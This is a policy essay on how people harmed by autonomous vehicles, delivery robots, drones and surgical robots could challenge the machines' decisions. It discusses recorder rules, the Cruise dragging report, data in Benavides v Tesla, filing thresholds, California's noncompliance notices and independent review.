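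In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed something closer to what a reviewer needs, an "ethical black box" that works like a flight recorder and continuously saves a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. It would suit a care robot as well as a car, but the proposal is not binding. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including accident investigators and lawyers. A hospital could demand a particular level when it buys a robot, but the standard does not set a required level.

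The most important new instrument is the UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted by a UN vehicle forum on 24 June 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as number 185. It requires manufacturers to equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data and to make that data available for oversight (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The recorder logs events such as the start of automated driving, and saves more detailed data around triggers such as collisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD guidance document*). The drafters also agreed to require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a trigger (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

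| Instrument | Raw sensor data | What the software perceived | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Motion and airbag data only | No | Binding where adopted |
| Recorder under UN Regulation 157 | No | No | Binding where adopted |
| Ethical black box | Yes | Yes | None |
| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the level | Depends on the level | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 185 | Around triggers, including images | Partly | Not yet in force |

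Regulation 185 is a large improvement, but relying on triggers is a weakness. The Waymo in Austin hit nothing, and a robot that blocks a wheelchair user may not brake hard, so neither event would necessarily make a recorder save images. More sensitive triggers have drawbacks too. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months.

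The first version also leaves out remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the topics for later work. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but not sidewalk robots or drones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that a UN working party had agreed that people could use the recorder's data to settle liability, but that this was not the primary goal. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the data retrievable through a publicly documented interface. That would help an expert who has permission to connect, but it wouldn't give an injured bystander that permission.

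UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month, but the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the six-month period for countries to object that the European Commission (2025) describes. The United States takes part through a parallel text. Each country must first put that text through its own process, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

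### The Cruise dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), and she was seriously injured.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, later found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. But the taxi classified its own collision with her as a side impact, and its software responded to side impacts by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the taxi did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Investigators could learn why the taxi pulled over only from its internal data.

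Cruise issued its first press statement before its staff knew about the dragging, and did not correct it afterwards. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, including some of those who briefed officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video to NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the mayor's office and others, and let them ask questions. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that other employees found out about the dragging "on the fly" while watching the video with regulators. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

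That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA a written report. The form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting.

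Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the original accident. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators.

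In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year term.

The two accounts of intent are partly compatible. Quinn Emanuel's most specific finding concerns the meetings, where Cruise did try to play the video, while the charge concerns the written report. A finding that evidence "does not establish" intent also does not rule it out. Still, the firm's broader conclusion that nobody sought to hide details of the accident fits poorly with the charge. Cruise's admission deserves more weight because it was against the company's interest, whereas the company had commissioned and paid for the firm's finding.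 But the admission is weaker evidence than a verdict, since a company may avoid a trial by accepting a charge it could have fought.

NHTSA had video of the dragging within a day, but it did not have an honest written account of what the video showed. An operator that gives a reviewer a video, or several gigabytes of logs, should therefore also have to list every contact and movement in writing, including those after the machine first stopped.

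### The missing data in Benavides v Tesla

In a Florida case against Tesla, the challengers could not get the data for five years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to find a dropped phone. His Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

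Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla immediately after the crash, and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. According to Electrek (2025), the snapshot included video and reached Tesla's server within about three minutes.

Two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician told him the data was corrupted, but later testified that he had never switched the computer on. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computer from the police and brought in a hacker who specialised in damaged Teslas. Tesla had suggested switching it on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because an automatic update could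 have overwritten the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data and the server's confirmation within minutes.

A Tesla engineer's testimony indicated that someone at the company had probably deleted its own copy of the data, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," its lawyer told the jury. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, though she ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. Her finding is a better guide than Electrek's description of Tesla's conduct as deception, since Electrek relied largely on the plaintiffs' case.

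The data did not settle the dispute over the crash. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. A driver relying on a warning from the car would have had very little time to react, although one watching the road might have seen the danger earlier.

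In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that data had been deleted alongside the punitive award, but no one outside the jury knows how much those suggestions influenced the award. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal (Carrier Management, 2026). UN Regulation 185 would not have helped here because, according to CTV News, it does not cover driver-assistance systems.

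### From the incident to the challenger's expert

The system has to start preserving data automatically, since an injured person may spend the first week in hospital. A collision, a hard stop or a call to the emergency services should lock the data from before and after the event. A complaint should do the same, because many harms don't trigger a sensor. The locked period should run until the machine is at rest and remote staff have finished instructing it. Cruise's video lasted 45 seconds, so a window ending seven seconds after the first impact could miss important events.

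The operator should then send a copy to a body it does not control, such as a regulator or an independent archive. The Benavides family had an outside copy only because the police had kept the car's computer. A delivery robot that drives away after a collision leaves no computer for the police to keep.

Integrity checks can show whether anyone has altered the record. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even one character. An operator can link the fingerprints in a chain,

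hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, xₙ),

where xₙ is the newest piece of the record and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If the operator sends the latest value to the outside body every minute, it can't later change an earlier piece without creating a mismatch. It could still delete the files, but the fingerprints would prove that they had existed. No fingerprint can show that a camera was working or that the software logged the right object.

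The retention period must extend past the deadline for filing a challenge, or the last people to file will find the evidence gone. Once someone files, the operator should keep the record until the case and any appeal are over. In Benavides, the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot about five and a half years after the crash.

Keeping everything is expensive. A robot with four cameras, each producing 5 megabits of video a second, generates 108 gigabytes in a 12-hour day. A fleet of 500 would need about 9.7 petabytes to keep 180 days of video. Keeping only one low-resolution stream per robot, at 0.5 megabits a second, would cut that to about 240 terabytes. An operator could keep all the low-resolution video and logs until after the deadline for challenges, and the full data for any incident it has locked. Someone who challenged a decision late would have poorer footage, but the reviewer could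 still compare it with the software's object list.

The challenger's own expert needs access to the recorded data, because an operator's engineers may not look for facts that hurt their employer. The expert should work from a forensic copy and have the keys and software needed to read it. The hacker in Benavides says that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. TRL, a British transport research company, describes an emerging UN expectation that "authorised parties" can retrieve recorded data. Regulators should make clear that these parties include an expert acting for a bystander.

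### A school's camera in Santa Monica

Even an honest and complete record shows a collision mainly from the machine's side. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a 9-year-old girl, who reported minor injuries, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026), NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after Waymo reported the collision, and the agency's notice said the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV.

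In March, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gave a fuller preliminary account, using footage from a school surveillance camera as well as the Waymo's cameras. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. She used the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo, so the school's camera probably had the better view of her getting out.

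This difference could affect the decision on a challenge. Children are more likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school than out of an empty parked SUV, and a reviewer might expect a driverless car to slow down more beside such a queue. The school also had no stake in Waymo's defence. But schools and shops may overwrite their footage quickly, so a reviewer should be able to send preservation requests on the day a challenge arrives, before deciding whether it has merit.

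### Offences for false or withheld information

An operator might ignore a preservation rule if breaking it would hurt less than losing a challenge. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds criminal penalties. Section 20 covers failure to comply with official notices demanding information. Section 24 covers false or withheld information relevant to vehicle safety, and section 25 creates an aggravated offence for cases involving death or serious injury. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that both the company responsible for a vehicle's self-driving system and a licensed operator can be prosecuted.

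The Act builds on a review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. In 2022 they recommended information offences with a defence for companies that had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This avoids much of the argument over intent in the Cruise case, because the company has to show that it took care. The UK's consultation on the detailed rules ran until March 2026.

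These offences protect the government's access to information. They would not by themselves punish an operator that told the regulator everything but refused to show an injured pedestrian the footage. A contest procedure therefore needs its own consequence for withholding evidence from a challenger. A simple one is to let the reviewer assume that missing data would have supported the challenger, unless the operator can show that it lost the data despite taking proper care.

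### Trade secrets and bystanders' privacy

Operators have a legitimate reason to protect their software. A log of every option a car's software evaluated could help a competitor copy the planning system, and an expert who examines the log may later work for that competitor. But a challenge rarely requires disclosing the whole system. An injured pedestrian needs to know what the software detected and chose in those few seconds, and her expert can examine the rest under a confidentiality order, on a computer the operator supplies. Cruise published Exponent's analysis with confidential business information removed.

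In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides the claim.

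The ruling concerns the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which may not cover a robot's decision to swerve. Its method would still work for robots, with the reviewer inspecting the disputed data privately, releasing what the challenger needs, and explaining any refusal.

Privacy is the harder objection, because most people in the footage have made no claim. A sidewalk robot films everyone it passes, and the longer an operator keeps the video, the more useful it becomes to the police, advertisers or thieves. Serve has already given footage to the Los Angeles police. A rule that protects challengers by preserving footage could create a large archive of other people's movements.

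Deleting the footage sooner would protect those people but disadvantage anyone the robot had injured. Article 18 of the GDPR addresses this conflict by letting a person ask a company to keep her data after the company no longer needs it, if she needs it for a legal claim. For everyone else, the operator can keep low-resolution video, encrypt it so that no one can open it without the outside archive's agreement, and delete it shortly after the filing deadline. Experts can usually work from copies with blurred faces, but the archive should keep the unblurred original because a dispute may depend on whether a pedestrian was looking at the robot.

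## Filing a challenge

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They had nobody to cite because state law tied moving violations to a human driver's licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot that then drives away knows much less than those officers, who were trained witnesses with the car in front of them. She also can't use the operator's record unless she can start a review.

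### Finding the machine and its operator

When California police report a driverless car, they record its licence plate, the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was on, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A bystander could supply most of these details for a car but can't tell whether software was driving, and a sidewalk robot may have no plate.

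A time and a place should be enough to identify the machine in a challenge, because operators log where their machines are. If several fleets use the same street, a city office can send the description to all of them and require each to answer. The filer then doesn't have to work out whether Uber Eats or Avride is responsible for a robot that carries both names. Drones are often too far away for anyone to read an identifying number. US rules require most of them to broadcast an identity and position by radio, but only the authorities can match that identity to an owner, so the authorities would have to pass the challenge on.

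Someone also has to answer the challenges that people file. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. California's 30-second answering rule covers calls from emergency officials but not from an injured cyclist. The cyclist can wait longer than a fire crew, as long as the call or web form produces a dated case number.

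### Who may file, and on what grounds

Any affected person should be able to file, and organisations need standing too. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that individuals usually acted when they had suffered a clear personal loss, while public-interest groups took up harms spread across many people. A wheelchair user delayed half a minute by a parked robot may not bother to complain, but a disability organisation could file a single challenge covering 400 such delays.

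The three main grounds for a challenge are that the machine misread the scene, that it read the scene correctly but followed the wrong rule, and that it followed its rule correctly but the rule was unjust. One Waymo recall involved the first two. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stated that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. A bystander would have seen the same thing in either case. A filing form should therefore ask what happened and leave the choice of ground until someone has read the log.

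An unjust rule is harder to challenge. Suppose a city permit requires robots to leave a 90-centimetre gap, and a robot leaves exactly that in front of a woman whose wheelchair needs a metre. She can't get past, even though the robot complied with its permit.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards and deliberately leave out challenges to those standards. Suppose a robot moves forward only if it estimates a probability above 99% that its path is clear. If the sensor data supported an estimate of 99.5% and a child stepped out anyway, the decision was wrong about the facts but right on the evidence. If the data supported only 90% and the software calculated 99.5%, the decision was also wrong on the evidence. An injured pedestrian might also object that the 99% threshold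 is too low. Banks and schools, the paper's main examples, bear some of the harm from their own mistakes. A robot's operator chooses the threshold while strangers bear most of the physical risk, so a contest procedure for robots should let people challenge the threshold.

### Enough to start a review and enough to overturn a decision

People can seldom prove their case when they file a challenge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the "triggering standard" if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the "overturn standard" if it is enough to reverse the original decision. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if the person can get enough information to meet the lower, triggering standard.

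A counterfactual explanation describes how a system's output would have changed if some input had been different. A rejected loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. A scooter rider cut off by a swerving robot might learn that it would have waited if she had been on foot. That is a good reason to examine the robot's log, because a robot should not give way to walkers and cut off scooters. It doesn't establish that the swerve was wrong, since the robot might have been avoiding a child.

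Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that common explanation methods, even when combined with sound intuitions, can show only that a model makes errors somewhere near the case in question. To overturn the decision itself, they look for other evidence:

- incorrect inputs, such as a log that lists a mobility scooter as a parked bicycle
- overruling evidence that the system ignored, such as a flagger's hand signal
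- equally well-supported models that disagree about the case

Incorrect inputs and ignored evidence are grounds for a challenge that apply easily to robots, although a reviewer would still have to check that correcting them would have changed the action. Disagreement between models is a weaker ground. A bank can reconsider a loan when its models conflict, but a robot in a closing gap has to act, and two good models may disagree simply because the decision was close. In a collision case, such a disagreement is a better reason to start a review than to assign fault.

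### Why the first bar should be low

The operator holds nearly all the evidence that could meet the overturn standard. If a filer needed that evidence to start a review, she could get it only through the review itself. The operator would also benefit from disclosing less. Huang and Grote note that organisations may have reason to hide errors that could lead to liability.

Suppose people challenge 100 robot actions, of which 30 were wrong, and one filer in five happens to have video, whether or not the action was wrong. A rule that requires video would reject 24 of the 30 justified challenges, and the challenges it admitted would be no more likely to be justified than the ones it rejected.

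Dropping the rule adds 80 reviews. If a first look at the log costs $100 and identifies 90% of wrong actions, those reviews cost $8,000 and find about 22 more errors, or roughly $370 per error. That is cheap for finding an error that injures someone, but expensive for finding one that causes a ten-second delay. Opening a log by mistake also does little harm, because it doesn't commit anyone to compensation or a recall.

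A workable initial requirement is that the challenger give a plausible account of what happened, with a time and place that the operator's location data does not contradict. The operator should have to give the reviewer that data. Otherwise, it could block a challenge by denying that its robot was there.

### Deadlines, fees and the first reply

The deadline should run from the day the person learned, or could reasonably have learned, that a machine was involved. If the operator keeps its basic footage for just over 180 days, 180 days would be a reasonable limit for most complaints. People who file later with a good reason should still get a review. For a child, the filing period should not start until adulthood unless a parent files first. The operator would therefore have to lock the record of any injury to a child, for about a decade in a case like that of the nine-year-old girl whom a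 Waymo hit in Santa Monica.

Filing should be free. A $50 fee would be small compared with the harm of a broken clavicle, but it would stop nearly all complaints about blocked sidewalks, and those complaints are useful mainly in large numbers. Filing should also not delay a lawsuit. When people in Arkansas sued over an algorithm that had cut their home care, the state argued that they first had to exhaust its own procedures. According to Pi and colleagues, the state's Supreme Court rejected the argument.

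Within a few days, the filer should learn which company ran the machine, whether remote staff were involved, that the operator has locked the record, who will decide the challenge, and by when. An explanation of the action can follow, but the filer should not have to rely on one that the operator picked. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same event. For example, "the robot would have waited in better light" and "the robot would have waited if you had been on foot" may both be true, but the operator has reason to prefer the first because it is much less embarrassing. Huang and Grote discuss this risk as "explanation hacking".

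Supplying every relevant counterfactual is impractical. If n features should not have affected the action, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to change, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. For a robot, the challenger's expert could request perhaps 20 replays on the original software, with the scooter swapped for a walker or moved half a metre. A replay is only a simulation, but the operator would find it difficult to steer the result if the expert chose the changes.

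### California's notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how officers deliver it. The officer may first tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers in the car or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.

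The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. The officer can do this if the car's driving reasonably seemed to endanger other people. A manufacturer that misses either deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The memo sets no deadline for the DMV's own review.

The DMV can then request video from the start of the stop, and data on the car's speed, braking and steering commands. A DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department will review each incident, investigate where necessary and decide what the manufacturer must fix. If the problem continues, the department can restrict or suspend the permit.

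The DMV's power to restrict a permit is new. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke one, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The DMV can now impose a smaller fleet, exclude certain areas, road types, hours or weather, or require a person in the car. The manufacturer can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

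### No fine, and a detour through the accused company

The Assembly's briefing makes two main criticisms of the notice: it carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do after receiving it. A human driver, by contrast, pays a fine and can eventually lose her licence.

A fine would probably add little, judging by Waymo's parking tickets. Gazetteer SF (2026) found that Waymo received $957,008 in San Francisco parking fines between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. That is about $115 for each of some 8,300 tickets. If Waymo had 1,000 cars in the area on average, it paid around $52 per car per month. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Electrek (2026) that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". Losing access to a type of road is far more expensive. Larger fines might work for specific harms. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous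 vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a San Francisco supervisor has sought them for driverless cars that impede emergency crews.

A worse problem is that the DMV does not have to act, no matter how many notices a company receives. Human drivers accumulate points under published rules. The DMV could similarly commit to opening an investigation once a company exceeds a set number of notices per million miles for the same violation.

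The briefing also points out that police need not send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how police could check whether the company forwarded the notice. This criticism is stronger, because a company that hides a notice risks its permit only if the DMV learns that the notice existed. Cruise's incomplete crash report shows that the risk of penalties doesn't always make companies disclose everything. Telling the company promptly is useful because it can start fixing the fault, but the officer could email the DMV at the same time with almost no extra effort.

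The notice also does little for the person who was hurt. Only a peace officer can issue one, and the process is between the manufacturer and the DMV. An injured cyclist can ask an officer to write a notice, but the officer must have observed the violation. Nothing in the memo provides the cyclist with a decision or compensation.

It is hard to tell how often police have used the notice. On 10 November 2026, a driverless Waymo sped past traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, came dangerously close to a highway patrol car and appeared to try to pass it. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, mentions no notice, and the highway patrol had not commented. A count may eventually appear, because the California DMV proposed that manufacturers include the notices in the data they report. The count would be more reliable if police departments published their own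 totals for comparison.

### Pausing a machine, a route or a fleet

Any pause in operations while a challenge is open should be limited as closely as possible to the suspected fault. A loose camera justifies withdrawing one robot, and a wrong map justifies closing one route. A software fault affects every robot, but making them all slow down near scooters may be enough.

Let q be the chance that the challenge has exposed a real fault, n the number of further injuries a real fault would cause before the review ends, and H the harm from each. A pause that would prevent those injuries is worth its cost c if

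qnH > c.

If there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, and a real fault would likely cause two more injuries with $50,000 of harm each, the expected harm is $10,000. Slowing the fleet near scooters for two weeks is worthwhile at a cost of $3,000. Withdrawing all 500 robots for the same period would cost $350,000, since each earns $50 a day, which is far more than the expected harm. If the likely result were two deaths, valued at $5 million each, the expected harm would be $1 million, and the operator should withdraw the whole fleet unless a narrower measure would work.

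Waymo's freeway service shows how such pauses work. In May 2026, the company halted freeway trips in several markets while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones (FOX Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). It filed the recall report on that defect in July, and its cars later returned to freeways. On 17 November, the DMV barred them from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

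Waymo then stopped all its freeway driving in the United States, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

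The November order was well targeted, because it removed the cars from the roads where the suspected fault occurred and left the city service alone. It is unclear whether any police notice contributed to the order. If a pause follows a serious challenge, someone other than the operator should decide when the machines return. In May, Waymo chose when to pause and expected to resume once it had updated its software, and the same kind of problem came back.

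Some pauses have to take effect before anyone can challenge them. In California, local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

### Triage and bad-faith filings

Intake staff should review reports of injuries, blocked emergency vehicles and suspected fleet-wide faults first. They can group complaints about the same event and send an automatic first reply to trivial ones.

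If challenges are easy to file and can pause a fleet, some people will file false ones. A competitor might want a rival's robots off the street, and some people dislike the robots themselves. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Because robots keep detailed records of where they were, a computer can check a complaint against the location data in seconds and reject an invented collision, as long as the operator can't edit that data.

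Filers should give a name and contact details, which the reviewer can withhold from the operator if there is a risk of retaliation. They should face a penalty for statements they know to be false. A single unsupported complaint should not pause more than one machine. Pausing a route or fleet should require further evidence, such as an injury, a matching complaint or a suspicious log entry. The procedure should not limit how often one person may file, because a wheelchair user who meets robots twice a day could have dozens of valid complaints.

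### How few people contest a decision

Too few filings is probably a bigger problem than too many. The best figures come from outside robotics. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide US government health cover, mostly to older people, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

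That leaves about 2.8 million unappealed denials. People tend to appeal their best cases, so the success rate would surely have been lower among the rest. If even one in ten of the unappealed denials was wrong, about 280,000 people went without an approval they should have had. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

People may well challenge a smaller share of robots' decisions than of Medicare denials, because someone forced off a sidewalk by a robot gets no written notice with instructions for appealing and has no equivalent of the doctor who may help a Medicare patient. In 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority warned state regulators that reported stops by driverless cars were probably a fraction of the total. Many happened late at night when few people were around, and many witnesses wouldn't think of calling 911.

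Even an excellent reviewer can catch only the wrong decisions that people challenge. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 wrong decisions, people challenge 12% of them, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, or 96. If the reviewer caught 90% instead, that would add 12, while doubling the share that people challenge would add 96.

The study by Pi and colleagues can't be used to estimate a success rate for AI disputes, because they chose well-documented cases and disputes that fail quietly are seldom documented. It is more useful for understanding how institutions respond after someone files. Institutions denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the system, withheld information, or made small and late concessions. The study cites Cruise as an example of playing down harm. Some disputes brought relief to individuals, some changed or ended the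 system, some changed wider policy, and others achieved little.

Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to one institution, and that institution had an easy alternative. But a dispute over Idaho's formula for disability care budgets has lasted fourteen years. The state called the formula a trade secret and, by 2026, had still not fully carried out a 2017 settlement.

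A collision with a robot is immediate and fairly easy to trace, which should help the person who files a challenge. But an operator cannot easily replace its driving software, so it may compensate one injured person but resist changing the system. Complaints about blocked sidewalks are at a further disadvantage because each harm is small.

### When the affected person cannot file

The most seriously injured people are often the least able to file a challenge. They may be dead, unconscious or too young, or they may not know that a machine made the decision. Someone else then has to start the review, and each way of arranging this leaves out different people.

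| Who starts the review | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: referral is automatic after an injury | Deaths, coma, children | Misses harm that no sensor or report registers |
| A clinician or police officer | People who don't know a machine was involved | May not know either, or may be partly to blame |
| A relative, guardian or organisation | Disputes that need someone to argue the case | Depends on money, contacts and access |

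Automatic referral should be the default for death and serious injury because it doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or courage. California already collects much of the necessary information. Manufacturers there must report crashes under every type of permit. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it was stuck, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A city could match those reports with ambulance records to find patients who never learned why help was late. At present the regulator receives the reports, but they don't open a case for the patient.

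Manufacturers must report hard braking only if the vehicle has a testing permit and the road has a speed limit of at least 35 mph. If a robotaxi in commercial service brakes sharply and a cyclist falls while avoiding it, the incident may go unreported unless someone chooses to report it.

In surgery, a clinician usually has to report a suspected error, because a patient under anaesthetic can't know whether a harmful cut came from the surgeon's hand movement or the robot's software. If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, US rules require the hospital to report it to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. But the staff who judge whether the robot may have contributed may have operated it themselves, and the report does not decide the patient's claim. The hospital should therefore also have to tell the patient or the family that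 a robot was involved and how to file a challenge. An automatic referral after any unexplained serious injury in robotic surgery would cover cases that staff don't report.

Many victims of war depend on representatives to file challenges for them. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. People controlled the drone, so the case illustrates the difficulty of filing a challenge, not a mistake by an AI system. The US military first defended the strike, then admitted the error 19 days after the attack, once journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's last day. His employer spoke publicly for him and his family.

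Few families in a war zone have an American employer or a newspaper to take up their case. Any credible report that an armed drone has killed a civilian should start a review by investigators outside the unit that carried out the strike. Aid and human rights organisations should be able to submit these reports without a relative's signature, because a strike may leave no surviving relatives.

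## Keeping reviewers independent

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Koopman reports that Waymo refused. Waymo may have had good reasons, but it was deciding a complaint about its own cars, which breaks the rule against judging one's own case. Sending such complaints to an "independent" reviewer helps only if the reviewer is independent of the operator, and an operator can use the word for a retired judge or for one of its own engineers. Outsiders can test a claim of independence more easily if they break it into parts.

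### Seven parts of independence

| Part | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| No earlier role | Whether the reviewer designed, approved, supervised or has already defended the action |
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the reviewer, for how long, and who can end the appointment |
| Pay and targets | Whether income, bonuses or speed targets depend on the results |
| Case assignment | Whether chance or a fixed rule decides who gets each case |
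| Access to the record | Whether the reviewer can open the raw data without asking the operator |
| Power over the outcome | Whether a finding takes effect or the operator can ignore it |
| Published reasons | Whether outsiders can read the findings, including those that clear the operator |

A reviewer can pass most of these tests and still fail as a safeguard. Suppose a delivery company hires a retired judge on a one-year contract. She played no part in any robot's behaviour, and her fee is the same whoever wins. But the company can decline to renew her contract, which gives her a reason not to annoy it. A single five-year term would solve that problem, but her review still wouldn't be independent if she saw only the video clips the company picked.

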